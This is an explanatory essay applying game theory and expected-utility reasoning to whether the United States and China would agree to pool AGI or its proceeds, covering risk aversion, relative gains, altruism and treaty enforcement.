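# Would governments agree to share AGI? The incentives for states to hold it in common

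## What would it mean for states to hold AGI in common?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do nearly all the work people now do for pay. Researchers have proposed various plans for governments to develop it jointly through an international organisation, so that no single country controls it. The plans draw on Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and a failed American proposal of 1946 for the international control of atomic energy.

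Whether governments would agree to any such plan depends largely on their incentives. A state that signs gives up its chance of sole ownership in exchange for a promised share, and if a rival builds AGI first, receiving that share depends on the rival's willingness to honour the promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when such a bargain is worth signing and when states would keep to it.

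### Why it matters who gets there first

People use the term AGI loosely. *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, defines it strictly as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. An AI that outperformed every mathematician but could not wire a house would not qualify.

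A system that qualifies as AGI can also do AI research, so it could speed up the development of its successors. Researchers call a long, fast run of such improvement an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a large enough explosion would quickly take the first AGI project to superintelligence and give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and take most future resources. The project might automate more than 99% of its economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, sabotage competing projects, or seize the resources of space before anyone else. Forethought admits that this list is speculative.

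It also allows that not much might happen. Bottlenecks could slow progress, competitors could soon catch up, and governments could adapt calmly. How much the leading project would gain depends on how fast AI improves after AGI, how long the improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders, such as the foreign firms that supply its chip-making equipment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. That lead would be trivial if AI improves at an ordinary industrial pace, but it could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. Nobody can measure the gain in advance, so a government deciding on a treaty has to act on what it believes the leader would gain.

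Companies build most of the leading systems today, but states are the natural actors to consider. A government starts out with far more hard power than any company on its soil. It can monitor the company and take it over once the stakes become clear.

### What states could pool

"Sharing AGI" might mean sharing the technology, control over its use, or the proceeds. The technology consists mainly of model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine a system's behaviour, and the computing power to train and run it. Control is the right to decide what the system does, what rules it follows and who may use it. The proceeds are the money, goods and newly valuable resources that result.

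Forethought's proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", would divide ownership, physical control, votes and profits in different ways. The organisation would own the models, but each founding member would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and half of the computing power would sit on American territory. Votes would follow equity. The United States would have 52%, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone, while major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds. Profits would also follow investment, but companies could buy equity without getting a vote, and countries outside the organisation would receive some of the profits if they did no large unauthorised training of their own and attacked no member. The other founding members would together hold 15% of the equity, which could bring them very large profits but would give them little influence over ordinary decisions.

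Proceeds are easy to divide, at least on paper, because a treaty can split a sum in any proportion. Control is harder to share, because two owners who want a system to do incompatible things cannot both have their way. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that if two nations cannot agree on what policy a jointly owned AI should follow, joint ownership may look worse to them than building one system each, which leads back to an arms race.

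Some plans would pool only the proceeds of AGI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines "benefit sharing" as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic or wider social benefits of AI, and finds that different parties support the idea for different reasons. The UN's AI advisory body has argued for it on grounds of sustainable development and self-determination, while Trump administration officials have stressed access to American AI abroad as a way to counter adversaries' influence. The country that builds AGI would have to give up much less under such an arrangement, but it would keep control of the weights, the computers and the decisions, so everyone else would have to rely on it to pay.

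A *pooling agreement* here is a treaty under which states place future AGI, or the right to its proceeds, in a body they own together. To constrain its members, the body would probably need to be supranational, meaning that it could make decisions that bind even the member states that voted against them.

### Owning AGI and merely policing it

Many proposals for international AI governance do not include shared ownership. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) distinguishes an "International Monopoly", in which a single body has exclusive control of a dangerous technology, from "International Verification", in which an agency monitors what states do with technology they own. The IAEA, the standard model for inspection, checks reactors and fuel that belong to its member states.

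*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty for licensing and banning. It measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, or FLOP. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would be strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the coalition enforcing these limits would own no AGI, because the treaty is meant to keep anyone from having one until it is safe to build.

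The classic example of ownership is the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all uranium and thorium, down to the mines. One organisation can be both owner and inspector. The IAEA is best known for inspecting other people's nuclear material, but it also keeps some itself in a fuel bank, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites as a case of an international body holding a dangerous technology.

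States have to bargain over who gets how much only if they own AGI in common. Under a ban there is no AGI to divide, and under inspection each state keeps what it builds. Common ownership also changes what states must accept. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than a verification scheme, because monitors would only have to make sure that nobody can build the technology outside the monopoly, rather than check whether each national training run is of a permitted kind. In exchange, states would give up some sovereignty. A joint owner would still need a rule against competitors. Members of Forethought's organisation would need its approval, and have to accept oversight, for any training run of their own above 10^27 FLOP.

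### The game in three stages

Stripped down, the situation looks like this. There are two states, say the United States and China.

1. Today, each state signs the pooling agreement or refuses. If either refuses, the race goes on and both face the no-deal outcome.
2. Later, someone develops AGI. When the states signed, neither knew who it would be.
3. The holder hands over what it promised, or keeps it.

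The main difficulty is that states make the promise while they are still uncertain who will win, and the winner has to keep it once that uncertainty is gone. Forethought points out that a project with a decisive advantage might give power back, for instance by releasing its models or passing the weights to political leaders, but that doing so would be its own choice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on exercises in which players act out an AI race, illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical in which China agrees to let Western states develop radically transformative AI independently even if China develops it first. The question is what would stop China from reneging once it had done so.

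The stage at which the main danger arises depends on what the states pool. If they pool only the proceeds, a national project wins the race, and stage three simply tests whether the winner pays the others. If they pool the technology from the start, the common body builds AGI, and no member should be able to withhold it. The dangers then are that a member might run a secret project during stage two, or that somebody might take control of the common body, which is a matter of institutional design.

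Even stage one is a long way off. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* says that present conditions make cooperation on AI appear "near impossible". That judgement is about current diplomacy and leaves open whether states would gain from signing if they could get to a negotiation.

### Putting numbers on the bargain

To compare a certain share with a gamble, economists use *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. For a state that values every unit of resources equally:

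- A coin toss for 100 units or nothing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50
- A guaranteed 60 units: 1 × 60 = 60

This state should take the 60.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the method to two great powers. Each controls 10 units of resources now. Whichever of them wins a decisive strategic advantage will control 10,000, and the other will fall back to 1. The example assumes that without a deal exactly one of the two will win, and that both agree on the odds. Four symbols describe it:

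- **W** is what the winner of the race holds, 10,000 units.
- **L** is what the loser holds, 1 unit.
- **p** is a state's chance of winning. Its rival's chance is 1 − p.
- **s** is the share of the 10,000 that a state receives under the agreement.

Write u( ) for the utility a state attaches to an amount of resources. Refusing to sign is then worth p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L), and signing, if everyone keeps the agreement, is worth u(s × W). A state will sign only if it expects to do at least as well that way:

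u(s × W) ≥ p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L)

This is the *participation constraint*. It must hold for every state whose signature the treaty needs, given that state's own p and s.

Suppose the odds are even, the treaty offers each side half, and both sides value every unit equally. Signing yields 5,000 units, while racing yields an average of 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5, so both states refuse to sign. No other split would work, because each state would need slightly more than half. The margin is tiny, but the example shows that a guaranteed share has no advantage over a gamble with the same average unless some other factor favors sharing. That factor could be the danger of the race itself, concern for the other side's welfare, or *concave utility*, under which each further unit is worth less than the one before.

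Unequal odds make a bigger difference. A leader, meaning a state with a high chance of building AGI first, expects about 9,000 units from racing if its p is 0.9, so with these preferences it would readily reject an even split. The laggard expects about 1,001 and would gladly accept half.

An agreement that states are willing to sign also needs *incentive compatibility*, which means that each member does best by complying once it has signed. In the even split example, suppose one state's national project has just won. The state ends up with 5,000 units if it keeps its promise and 10,000 if it breaks it, so it does better to break it unless it would lose at least 5,000 units in some other way. Concave utility doesn't change this, because a state that values the second 5,000 less than the first would still rather have both. Economists use the term *time inconsistency* when a plan is best when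 it is made, but its maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

The participation and incentive compatibility constraints can fail at different stages. Participation fails most obviously at stage one, when a state is offered too small a share. If the treaty lets members withdraw, participation can fail again at stage two, because p changes with every new result and a state that signed at even odds may later be far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that an actor may want governance less as it becomes more confident of winning. Incentive compatibility can fail at stage two, when a member of a joint project holds back its best researchers or secretly trains a rival system, and at stage three, when the winner is supposed to pay but may refuse.

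*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could both gain from a binding deal made in advance, because each would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it. Once superintelligence exists, however, the winner no longer has any incentive to share, and governments can foresee this. If both expect the winner to keep everything, a treaty that promises each state 5,000 units really gives each an even chance of 10,000 or 1. Each already had those odds without a treaty, so neither has any reason to give something up for one.

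## Why would a state accept a share instead of trying to win everything?

Assuming for now that the winner of the race will keep its promise to share, a government must still decide whether a guaranteed share is better than a chance of taking everything. That depends mainly on how much it would value the second half of the prize once it had the first.

### The condition for signing

Under the participation constraint, a state signs only if it values its share, s × W, at least as highly as a chance p of winning W and a chance 1 − p of ending up with L:

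u(s × W) ≥ p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L)

Utility has no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can start from the freezing point of water or from somewhere else. Rearranging the condition gets rid of the problem. Subtract u(L) from both sides, then divide by the difference between winning and losing:

[u(s × W) − u(L)] ÷ [u(W) − u(L)] ≥ p

The left-hand side is how much better the state considers its share than defeat, as a fraction of how much better it considers victory than defeat. At even odds, the state should sign if that fraction is at least one half. The condition leaves out the 10 units each power holds today because, in this example, neither power keeps them if the race goes on.

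A state's *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount it values as highly as the gamble of trying to win everything. It will accept any larger amount. A division that suits both states therefore exists only if their certainty equivalents add up to less than the 10,000 available, and the difference is the surplus they can bargain over.

### What a chance at everything is worth

Forethought assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of their resources, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The utility function u(r) = log₁₀(r) has this property. Under it, victory (10,000 units) is worth 4, defeat (1 unit) is worth 0, and an even chance of each is worth 2. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, so each side would give up its chance at 10,000 for anything above 100. Together they need only 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.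 Any split that gives each side more than 1% is therefore better for both than racing.

Other utility functions give very different figures. Economists often describe a preference by its index of relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). A state with γ = 1, the logarithmic case, would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves its resources. A state with a lower γ would take the bet, and one with a higher γ would refuse it. The table repeats Forethought's calculation at even odds for several values of γ.

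| Utility function | γ | Certainty equivalent of each side | Surplus | Shares both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, u = r | 0 | 5,000.5 | none (1 unit short) | none |
| Square root, u = √r | 0.5 | about 2,550 | about 4,900 | 25.5% to 74.5% |
| Logarithmic, u = log₁₀(r) | 1 | 100 | 9,800 | 1% to 99% |
| Power function, u = −r^(−0.4) | 1.4 | about 5.3 | about 9,989 | 0.05% to 99.95% |
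| Reciprocal, u = −1/r | 2 | about 2 | about 9,996 | 0.02% to 99.98% |

In the square-root row, victory has a utility of √10,000 = 100 and defeat has a utility of √1 = 1. The coin toss therefore has an average utility of 50.5, which is the utility of about 2,550 units. In the last row, victory has a utility of −0.0001 and defeat −1, so the average is almost exactly −0.5, the utility of 2 units.

A state with γ = 2 would sign a treaty that left it with a fifth of what it holds today, because the alternative is an even chance of ending up with 1 unit. The size of the prize hardly matters to such a state, and the state's certainty equivalent is roughly twice whatever the loser keeps. If the loser kept 10 units instead of 1, the certainty equivalent would rise from 2 to about 20. It would rise from 100 to about 316 in the logarithmic case, and only from 5,000.5 to 5,005 in the linear case. A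 cautious government weighing a treaty should therefore worry less about how rich AGI would make the winner than about what would happen to the loser.

### Why certainty helps both sides

All the rows except the first rely on Jensen's inequality, a theorem about concave functions. It implies that if each additional unit is worth less than the one before, getting the average outcome of a gamble for certain is better than taking the gamble.

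Forethought illustrates this with two parties whose utility is the square root of the units they receive. A coin toss gives one of them 100 units and the other 25, so each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree beforehand to split the same 125 units equally, each gets 62.5 whatever the result, for a utility of about 7.9. The lucky party gives up 37.5 units and loses about 2.1 in utility, while the unlucky party gains about 2.9. Since neither knows beforehand which it will be, both can expect to gain by agreeing.

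When both sides have even odds of winning, even slight risk aversion makes an equal split attractive. With γ = 0.01, which makes utility almost linear, the gamble's certainty equivalent is about 4,966, so each side prefers a guaranteed 5,000. Strong risk aversion matters when the split is lopsided, because one side then has to accept much less than half.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that a sure 20% is worth more than a 20% chance of everything. This relies on the same theorem, and it assumes that the deal is binding and that both governments have concave utility over power as well as wealth. With linear utility the claim narrowly fails in the example, because the sure share gives 2,000 units and the gamble gives an average of 2,000.8. A state with concave utility might still refuse 20% if it had a better chance of winning. At even odds, a state with logarithmic utility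 would readily accept that share, but one with square-root utility would want at least 25.5%.

A deal is possible even if only one side is risk-averse. Suppose one power has linear utility and the other logarithmic. Their certainty equivalents add up to about 5,100, which leaves about 4,900 of the 10,000 units to bargain over. They could agree on 60% for the first power and 40% for the second. The first would in effect insure its rival against ruin, and would receive about 1,000 units more than the race is worth to it on average. A cautious power could even reach a deal with one that likes risk. If the risk-seeking power's utility is u(r) = r², it values the coin toss as much as a guaranteed 7,071 units, and a cautious rival could offer that much and still prefer the deal to the race. Two risk-seeking powers of this kind would together want more than 14,000 units, so no split of the 10,000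 would satisfy both.

### Whose preferences count?

Most of the evidence on whether states have concave utility is about individuals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people usually have an index of relative risk aversion above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis used 1.4. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, 2020) argue that most actors value extra wealth less as they get richer, and that the same is plausibly true of power. They suggest that most people would much rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They conclude that an insurance-like scheme to spread the gains from superintelligence would be generally advantageous while nobody knows who will build it.

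If a government shared its country's resources equally among its citizens and wanted only what they wanted, the nation would have the same index as its citizens, because doubling the national total would double everyone's portion. With γ = 1.4, the citizens would want their government to sign any agreement that gave the country more than 5.3 units.

But national leaders would negotiate the treaty, and they have their own interests. Suppose a ruler rates defeat at 0 and victory at 100, but rates a half share at only 30 because he expects to lose office if he shares power with a foreign rival. An even chance of victory is worth 50 to him, so he should refuse the half share, however much his citizens would like the deal. Advanced AI might make it easier to ignore them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of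 the wider elite or the public, and keep more of the national output for itself. Their example about controlling ten lives also concerns typical people, and someone who has spent decades working to govern a great power is probably not typical in this respect.

Leaders could also be more cautious than their citizens. A ruler who already lives as well as money allows has little to gain from a larger economy and may expect to lose his freedom or his life if he is defeated. Concave preferences seem a reasonable guess for the public of either country, but a small ruling group's preferences could be concave or convex.

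*Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill, 1998) explains why it is hard to infer leaders' attitudes to risk from their behavior alone. Writers on international relations have treated the British and French intervention at Suez in 1956 as a sign that those governments accepted risk, and Eisenhower's decision to stay out as a sign of caution. But a risk-averse leader will also choose the uncertain course if its expected utility is higher. To judge the leader's attitude to risk, we would also need to know how he rated the outcomes and what he thought the odds were.

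O'Neill has a more basic objection too. Concavity means that equal additions bring smaller and smaller gains, so it makes sense only if there is a scale on which one can mark off equal additions. Dollars provide one. Most international decisions involve a bundle of objectives with no common unit, such as security, territory and prestige. Even when a scale exists, the choice of scale can reverse the diagnosis. O'Neill describes an investor who looks risk-seeking when one measures the outcome as an annual interest rate, and risk-averse when one measures the same outcome as the sum in the account ten years later. (With O'Neill's formula the reversal occurs at interest rates above about 6%.)

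In Forethought's example, too, a state with logarithmic utility is risk-averse if we count units of resources and risk-neutral if we count orders of magnitude, though its choices are the same either way. So we can't take a finding that states are risk-averse in border disputes and apply it to AGI. The condition for signing still holds, because a leader can decide whether half of everything is better than a coin toss for all of it without measuring either on a scale. The certainty equivalents and the surplus depend on having a scale, so they make sense for energy, land or computing power, but much less sense for security or national standing.

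Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. They tend to be cautious about gains and to gamble when they hope to avoid a loss. A government that starts from the 10 units it holds today would see 5,000 as an enormous gain and should want to secure it. If it has instead come to think of AGI as rightfully its own, it would see the same 5,000 as the loss of half its property and might prefer to race. O'Neill warns that the problem of scales affects prospect theory even more than ordinary utility theory, so the theory offers at best a hint that official talk of winning the AI race could by itself make a treaty harder to accept.

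### Cheap aims and aims without limit

Extra resources matter less once people have enough for most of what they want. Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. They imagine a world economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare. By their figures, the economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or double about six times. A country of 1.4 billion people could then pay each of its citizens the same income with less than 1% of world output.

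A government whose main aim was a comfortable and secure life for its people would have little reason to risk everything for more than it needed. Suppose the whole prize is 10,000 units, and a state wants 100 and has no use for more. If it races with even odds, it gets 100 useful units if it wins and 1 if it loses, an average of 50.5. A treaty could give it all 100 with just 1% of the prize. It would hardly matter if its rival had unlimited ambitions, since the rival could have the other 99%.

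Some aims are much harder to satisfy. A religious or political movement might want as many people as possible to live by its principles, or as much of the universe as possible to contain a particular kind of happiness. Doubling its resources would then roughly double what it achieved, which makes its utility linear. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), values on this cosmic scale are very unusual today but may spread, for two reasons. People who reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers may be more likely to adopt them. And once people are rich enough to have satisfied most of their other wishes, they may turn to those that are hardest to exhaust, including selfish ones. A government with concave utility today could therefore have successors who want everything, and they would have another reason to regret the treaty.

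Ideological differences don't rule out a bargain. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of future, while a minority of total utilitarians wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the whole Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A bargain is harder when both sides have linear aims, meaning that they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. Forethought thinks that each would probably do about as well by keeping its own resources, unless they found a way to use them that served both. In some cases, it expects groups with superficially similar views to have less to offer each other than groups whose views differ more. Two groups that care about worship but have different gods want the same resources for incompatible purposes, whereas a group that cares about worship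 and one that cares about the environment may be able to trade.

If both sides have linear aims, then, a pooling agreement creates no surplus to divide, as in the first row of the table. There is a surplus if at least one side has limited aims. But Bostrom and colleagues note that a value can be satisfied with few resources only if nobody directly opposes it. If a government wanted a rival system of government to exist nowhere, no share below 100% would satisfy it, and its opponent could not secure its own safety by offering 99%.

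### What if states mainly want to be ahead?

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about what it holds itself. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, international relations scholars debated whether this is true. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states could cooperate without a world government and that international institutions helped them do it. Joseph Grieco replied for the realist school in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a partner's gains can become a threat, because no authority protects states from one another. In his view, states are "defensive positionalists", whose fundamental goal is to prevent others from improving their relative position. They will turn down an arrangement that would make them much better off if they expect a partner to gain more.

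Grieco expressed the idea as a utility function:

utility = own payoff − k × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

The coefficient k is always positive and measures how sensitive the state is to gaps in gains. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that this function doesn't match Grieco's own rule. Suppose a state expects 25 units from an arrangement and its partner expects 60. The state should refuse under the rule because its partner gains more. But with k = 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it should accept under the function.

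Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without an agreement. A state may hate that an ally will profit more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. With k = 0.7, a 40% share of 10,000 units has a utility of 4,000 − 0.7 × 2,000 = 2,600. The state should compare this with the utility of racing, not with zero. On Grieco's function, victory in the race is worth about 17,000, because the winner also enjoys its lead, and defeat is worth about −7,000. The average is 5,000.5, so the state should refuse a 40% share. It should also narrowly refuse an even split, which has a utility of 5,000.

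The figure of 5,000.5 is the same as for a state with linear utility that doesn't care about gaps, because at even odds the hope of being far ahead exactly cancels the fear of being far behind, whatever the value of k. But a truly defensive state would mind being behind more than it enjoyed being ahead. In the extreme case, a lead adds nothing and only a deficit hurts. With the same k, victory is then worth 10,000 and defeat still about −7,000, so the race is worth only about 1,500. This state would welcome an even split and accept any share above about 35%. Worry about relative position can thus be a reason to sign when the alternative is an even chance of total defeat, although realists present it as an obstacle to cooperation.

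Bargaining becomes impossible if each side cares only about being ahead, and values a lead as much as it dislikes an equal deficit. Let each state's utility be its own resources minus its rival's. The two utilities then add up to zero in every outcome:

- If one side wins the race, it has +9,999 and the other −9,999.
- If a treaty divides the prize 60–40, one side has +2,000 and the other −2,000.
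- If a treaty divides it equally, both have 0.

At even odds, the race is also worth 0 to each. An even split leaves both exactly as well off as racing, and any other split leaves one of them worse off, so that one will refuse. At any odds, no split can make both better off than racing, because their payoffs always add up to zero. Even if cooperation doubled the prize to 20,000 units, an equal share would still put neither side ahead of the other.

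*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes a similar argument about bargaining in general. When two states divide something of fixed size, one can do better only if the other does worse, so all gains are relative. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. The agreement may have brought goodwill, but India still got less of the territory than it wanted. The argument holds when comparing any two ways of dividing the prize, but a treaty on AGI could still benefit both sides because it would replace a gamble. Two risk-averse states can both prefer a fixed division to a gamble over the same total.

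Robert Powell argued that scholars had confused causes with effects when they assumed that states care about gaining more than their rivals. According to the same essay, he thought that how much a state cares about this depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, including whether attack is easier than defence. His point suggests a pessimistic reading of the AGI race, since a decisive strategic advantage would let one state dominate another. It also means that a treaty could change the preferences that stand in its way. If a common body built AGI and no member could use it against the others, a member with a somewhat larger share of the wealth would be less frightening. If the states pooled only the proceeds, one of them would still control the technology, and its rivals would still have good reason to worry about its lead.

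Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. For example, suppose each state cares only about how far it is ahead of the average of all the others, and two of them make a deal that gives each 100 extra units. If they are the only two states, neither gains on the other. With three states, the average of the others rises by 50, so each partner gains 50 units relative to that average. With eleven, each gains 90.

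Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the original situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Signing a pooling agreement need not be a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty takes effect only if both sides sign, so a state that prefers its share to the race loses nothing by offering to sign, although the temptation to cheat arises once the treaty is in force.

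*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) continued the argument without settling it. Grieco objected that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons states care about gaps in gains.

Snidal's 1991 finding about larger groups of states doesn't help much if the race is essentially between the United States and China, because Snidal agrees with the realists about the case of two rivals. More participants would make agreement easier, but partly because a few states could gain at the expense of those they left out. All the states in the world still couldn't gain together if they were dividing a fixed prize and each cared only about its lead over the others.

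## How much does it help if states care about one another?

So far, each state has valued only its own resources or its lead over its rival. Governments sometimes also want people in other countries to do well, and this changes both what a winner would do and what a state would accept in a treaty. To include it, let each state's utility depend partly on what the other has:

utility = u(own resources) + a × u(other's resources)

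The number a is the *altruism weight*. It is 0 if the state is indifferent to the other's fate, 1 if it cares about the other as much as about itself, and negative if it is hostile to the other.

### What a winner would give away unasked

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, worked out how much an altruist gives, using families as the main example. The giver keeps transferring resources until one more unit would be worth as much to the giver in the other person's hands as in their own. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth 1/r (times a constant) to someone who already holds r units. A winner who keeps y units and leaves the loser with x therefore stops when

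1 ÷ y = a ÷ x, which means x = a × y

The loser ends up with a fraction a/(1 + a) of the total. At a = 0.01 that is about 99 of the 10,000 units, and at a = 0.1 it is about 909. The winner hands this over without any treaty, because the loser's first few units matter much more than the winner's last few.

With linear utility, the winner gives nothing unless a is above 1, because each unit it gives away lowers its own utility by 1 and adds back only a through the loser's gain, however poor the loser is. When a is below 1, altruism therefore leads to sharing only if utility is concave, and the more concave the utility, the more the winner gives. With relative risk aversion γ, the loser ends up with a^(1/γ) times what the winner keeps. The table applies this to the utility functions from the previous section.

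| Utility function | γ | Loser's final holding at a = 0.01 | Loser's final holding at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 (no gift) | 1 (no gift) |
| Square root | 0.5 | 1 (no gift) | about 99 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | about 99 | about 909 |
| Power function | 1.4 | about 359 | about 1,618 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | about 909 | about 2,403 |

A fairly selfish winner could leave its rival much richer than the 10 units each power has today, if it has little use for the last part of its own fortune. A winner with the same altruism weight but cosmic ambitions would leave the rival with 1 unit.

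### Kinder rivals need a treaty less

With logarithmic utility and a weight of 0.01, the winner would keep a promise of up to 99 units without being forced to. But a treaty that promises so little achieves nothing, because the winner would give about 99 units anyway. If the treaty obliged it to pay 50, it would add the other 49 or so as a gift, and the loser would end up with the same amount as without a treaty. Becker found the same in families, where shifting income from one member to another doesn't change what anyone consumes, as long as the head of the family keeps giving to all of them.

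A treaty makes a difference only if it promises the loser more than the winner would have given anyway, and altruism does little to stop the winner from withholding the extra. If the treaty promises an even split, a selfish winner gains 0.30 in logarithmic utility by keeping everything. A winner that puts a weight of 0.01 on the loser's utility gains 0.28 by giving 99 units instead of the promised 5,000. With a weight of 0.1, it would still gain 0.19 by giving 909.

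Altruism also makes losing less bad. For a selfish state, the race at even odds is worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units. If both states have a weight of 0.01, each has an even chance of ending up with 9,901 units or 99, which is worth about 990. In general, the race at even odds is worth 10,000 × √a ÷ (1 + a), where a is the weight, so a weight of 0.1 raises the figure to about 2,875. At a = 1, the winner would voluntarily give away half, so a treaty to split the prize equally would add nothing.

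These certainty equivalents count only a state's own resources. An altruistic state also values what a treaty gives the other side, so it would accept a slightly smaller share for itself. At a = 0.01, the smallest share it would accept falls from 990 units to about 968. Each of two mildly altruistic states would therefore insist on nearly 10% of the prize, while two selfish states would each accept 1%. At a = 0.1, each would insist on about 26%.

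A treaty is still possible. Both states would still accept an even split, and at a = 0.01 they still have a surplus of more than 8,000 units to bargain over. But the treaty is worth less to states that care about one another. Moving from the race to an even split is like multiplying a selfish state's guaranteed resources by 50, and a mildly altruistic state's by only 5.

If only one of the two states is altruistic, that state bargains from a weaker position. Suppose one state has a weight of 0.01, its rival has a weight of 0, and both know this. The selfish rival would get 99 units even if it lost, so it would refuse any treaty offering less than about 995. The altruist can't expect the same generosity if it loses, so it would accept as little as about 97.

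### The trouble with being known to be kind

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described a related problem, the Samaritan's dilemma. If a person in need knows that someone will help them whatever they do, they have less reason to help themselves. The helper might do better by committing in advance to withhold help, but doesn't want to withhold it when the time comes.

A state that expects to win the AGI race might try to persuade others to sign by warning that any country that stays out will get nothing. But if it gives another country's welfare a weight of 0.1, then once it has won, it will prefer to give about 909 units even to a country that refused. This makes the winner's small promises credible, but it also means that a rival who understands the winner's preference can ignore the warning.

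The defeated state would also have little reason to rebuild. Suppose it could produce 50 units on its own, and the winner places a weight of 0.01 on its welfare. The winner would reduce its gift by almost 50 units, so the loser would end up with about 99.5 units instead of 99.

Becker drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar assumptions. According to his "rotten kid" theorem, even a selfish child will act to maximise the income of the whole family if a parent gives enough to everyone. The child's allowance depends on the total, so the child gains by taking a small loss to bring a sibling a larger benefit. Similarly, a defeated state that lived on the winner's gifts would have no reason to sabotage the winner's economy if the damage exceeded its own profit.

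However, the theorem doesn't remove the incentive to race. It applies when everyone knows who the giver will be and the giver acts last. During the race, each state can try to become the giver. At a = 0.1 the giver ends up with 9,091 units and the receiver with 909, so each state may be willing to waste a lot of resources to win.

### When states dislike each other

Becker treated envy and hatred as the reverse of altruism. Someone who feels better when another person is worse off may spend resources to harm them. In the AGI example, mild dislike does surprisingly little to prevent agreement if both states have logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, and the winner leaves the loser its 1 unit.

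- At a = −0.1, each side would accept about 158 units, compared with 100 if it were indifferent to the other.
- At a = −0.5, each would want about 951.
- At a = −1, each would want 5,000, so there is no surplus.

Two states that each put a weight of −0.5 on the other's welfare would therefore ask for about as much as two with a weight of +0.01. The hostile states ask for more because they resent what the other gets, and the friendly states ask for more because they have less to fear from defeat.

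But a hostile winner might not leave the loser alone. If it reduced the loser's holding from 1 unit to 0.01, two states with a weight of −0.1 would each accept a treaty share of only about 20 units. Hostility could then make both more eager to sign, because each would dread defeat more. It would also make the treaty harder to keep. At a = −0.1, a winner that reneged on an even split and left the loser with 1 unit would gain 0.67 in utility, more than twice what an indifferent winner would gain. (Some models of AI races include a similar term for enmity, which affects how much danger the competitors accept.)

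### What foreign aid reveals

Aid is the most obvious evidence of how much governments care about people abroad. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the members and associates of its donor committee gave $174.3 billion in official aid in 2025. That was 0.26% of their combined national income, down from 0.34% in 2024. If the winner of the AGI race gave away the same fraction, the loser would have 26 units. With logarithmic utility, this implies an altruism weight of about 0.0026, and a race at even odds would have a certainty equivalent of about 509 units.

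Some of that money has little to do with altruism towards poor countries. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) shows that donors spent $23 billion of it, or 13%, on refugees within their own borders. Counting money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, more than all the least developed countries combined. European governments may well sympathise with Ukrainians, but they also have a strong interest in preventing a Russian victory.

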